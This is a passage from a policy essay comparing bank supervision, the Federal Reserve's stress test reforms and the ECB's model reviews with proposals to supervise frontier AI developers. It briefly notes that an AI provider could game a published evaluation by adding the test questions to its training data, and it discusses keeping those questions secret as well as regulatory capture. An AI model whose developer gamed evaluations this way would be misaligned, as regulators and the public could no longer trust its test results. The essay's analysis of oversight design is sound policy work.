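Besides examining banks' models, the Federal Reserve uses its own in an annual stress test, which estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in a severe recession. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. For years the Fed described these models only in general terms.

Banks considered this unfair because a secret model could raise a bank's capital requirement by billions of dollars, and the bank couldn't check it for errors. In December 2024, banking groups sued. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, they argued that the secrecy violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules.

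The argument for secrecy is that banks would game a published test. A bank that knew the model understated the risk of one type of loan could buy more of those loans and pass the test more easily without being any safer. If many banks did this, they would all be exposed to the same risk that the test missed.

The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that back much of the American mortgage market, published its entire stress-test model as a regulation in 2001 and hardly updated it afterwards. Both companies still met the resulting capital requirement in early 2008, but the government had to take control of them that September. The outdated model did at least as much harm as any gaming, but the two problems are connected, because a model that is also a regulation is slow to change.

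The banks largely got what they wanted. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its models, how it designs the hypothetical recessions, and the scenarios for the next test. It adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). Every year, it will now invite comments on the scenarios and on material changes to the models.

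From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. If a bank's results imply a buffer of 3% in one year and 5% in the next, it will need 4% instead of 5%. The Fed expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much affecting their overall level. But when a bank's risks are growing, averaging delays part of the increase in its requirement.

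Barr, by then an ordinary member of the Fed's board, cast the only vote against the changes. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on a Chinese financial news site, that Barr warned they would significantly weaken the test and so make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official who now works for the advocacy group Better Markets, wants to separate the test from capital requirements altogether and use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

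The 2025 proposal contained one protection against gaming. The Fed would publish proposed scenarios by 15 October but test banks' balance sheets as they stood on 30 September, instead of 31 December (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). Banks therefore could not adjust those balance sheets after seeing the scenarios.

An AI regulator could borrow this idea by having the provider submit a fixed version of its model before the regulator reveals the test. Publishing everything is riskier for AI than for banks, because a bank has to buy and sell real loans to game a stress test, while an AI provider may only need to add the test questions to its training data. The regulator could still publish what it measures and how it scores the answers, while keeping the questions secret.

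### Lighter supervision in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 American policy has moved towards fewer supervisory findings, although Silicon Valley Bank's failure might have been expected to lead to more findings and faster repairs. Banks had long complained about "regulation through supervision", in which examiners in effect create rules without the public consultation that rulemaking requires. PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) gives examples such as findings that require a bank to change its software's default settings even though its controls work.

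In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting formal findings mainly to practices that could cause material financial harm and to actual breaches of banking law. Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May 2026 that the Fed was likewise concentrating on material financial risk and on what makes banks fail.

Both sides can cite Silicon Valley Bank. Its bonds and unreliable deposits were the kind of financial risk that Bowman wants examiners to concentrate on, and having 31 findings may have made it harder to see which ones mattered. But weak governance was an early warning, and examiners with a narrower mandate might not have acted on it until the losses appeared.

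On 17 April 2026, the agencies also replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. They now tell banks to adapt their controls to their size, complexity and how much they use models. Quartz (2026) reports that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that the agencies have said they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Open Banker, a newsletter on banking policy, welcomes the end of "check-box validations", which it says protected banks from examiners more than from losses.

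The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. The agencies plan to first ask for information about how banks use them. The agencies have perhaps the longest experience of any regulators in inspecting companies' models, but they have not yet decided how to treat the kind of model the AI Office supervises.

### Proposals to supervise AI companies like banks

Several writers besides Dario Amodei want governments to supervise AI developers in this way. Peter Wills makes the most careful case in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. He accepts that giving officials so much discretion is risky, and would use supervision only if no other form of regulation could achieve the goal and the goal is important enough to justify the risk. He concludes that supervising companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meets both conditions.

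GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* argues that supervision suits fields in which companies know more than the government, such as aviation and nuclear power. Supervision would let officials watch for risks and step in without restricting the technology too early. The law would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.

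That ban would serve the same purpose as a banking licence. A bank cooperates with its examiners partly because it can't operate without their approval. The AI Act doesn't create a licence that the Commission could withdraw.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds on Wills's work and proposes permanent teams that each follow one company. It argues that finance is a more useful comparison than nuclear power, even though nuclear accidents look more like the catastrophes people fear from AI. A permanent team would know which tests a company had run and which it had dropped, and could notice a change in a model without waiting for the company to report it.

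The Leap Journal (2026), an economics blog, doubts that old supervisory methods will work for AI. Supervisors came to trust a bank's credit scorecard by inspecting how the bank had built it, and its weighted factors then stayed the same for some time. AI models change continuously and behave probabilistically, and banks mostly rent them from others. The blog argues that demanding more documents and validation would therefore raise costs without giving supervisors much to inspect.

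Part of this objection doesn't apply when the supervised company is the developer. OpenAI has the weights, training records and test results that a bank using ChatGPT lacks. But its models still change, and their answers still vary. A permanent team would handle this better than an inspection every few years.

AI regulators who copied bank supervision would also be adopting a practice that bank supervisors themselves struggle to define. Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on bank supervision after the financial crisis, finds few if any parallels to it elsewhere in administrative regulation. He also observes that, even after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the agencies have not set out a reasonably clear principle to guide it (Tarullo 2026).

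### Capture

The LessWrong post names regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee, as the main problem with permanent supervision. This can happen without bribery, because examiners who spend years inside one company depend on its staff for information, get used to its way of thinking and may hope to work there. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its request and found its examiners too deferential to the banks.

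The ECB's model review used several safeguards. Some teams had a leader from another country's authority. Specialists from a different authority or the ECB itself usually checked each report before the bank received it. Consultancies had to keep project staff apart from their other staff, and project staff couldn't take on related work immediately afterwards.

These safeguards would be harder to reproduce in AI supervision. The ECB could draw on supervisors from many countries and compare 65 banks with one another. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they compete with regulators for the same few specialists. A ban on examiners joining the company they supervised would help, but extending it to the whole industry for several years might deter many good candidates from applying.

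### No equivalent of capital

Bank supervisors can express very different problems with a model in the same unit, capital. No safeguard can give an AI regulator this advantage. If the data leave out a bad year or the formula is wrong, the bank has too little capital, and the supervisor can correct for either problem by requiring more. The bank can also compare its forecasts with what happened, since thousands of borrowers default every year.

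A regulator can't order an AI provider to increase safety by a set percentage, as a bank supervisor can with capital. If an evaluation shows that a model gives too much help with biological weapons, the AI Office has to choose a particular remedy, such as a stricter filter or checks on users' identity, and judge whether it will be enough. Requiring the provider to hold extra capital could help it pay for damage, but wouldn't make an attack less likely.

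Loans to large companies and other banks resemble the AI case more closely. These borrowers rarely default, so a bank may have almost no losses of its own to learn from. The ECB's investigators found at least one serious shortcoming in 96% of their examinations of models for such loans. When they couldn't tell how wrong a loss estimate was, they often let the bank keep its model but imposed a minimum value for the estimate, taken from the standard rules.

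An AI regulator could use the same approach for dangers that nobody can measure well, by requiring basic safeguards for every model above a certain level of ability, whatever the provider's own tests found. The ECB could take its minimum from existing rules, but for AI someone would first have to decide what the basic safeguards should be.
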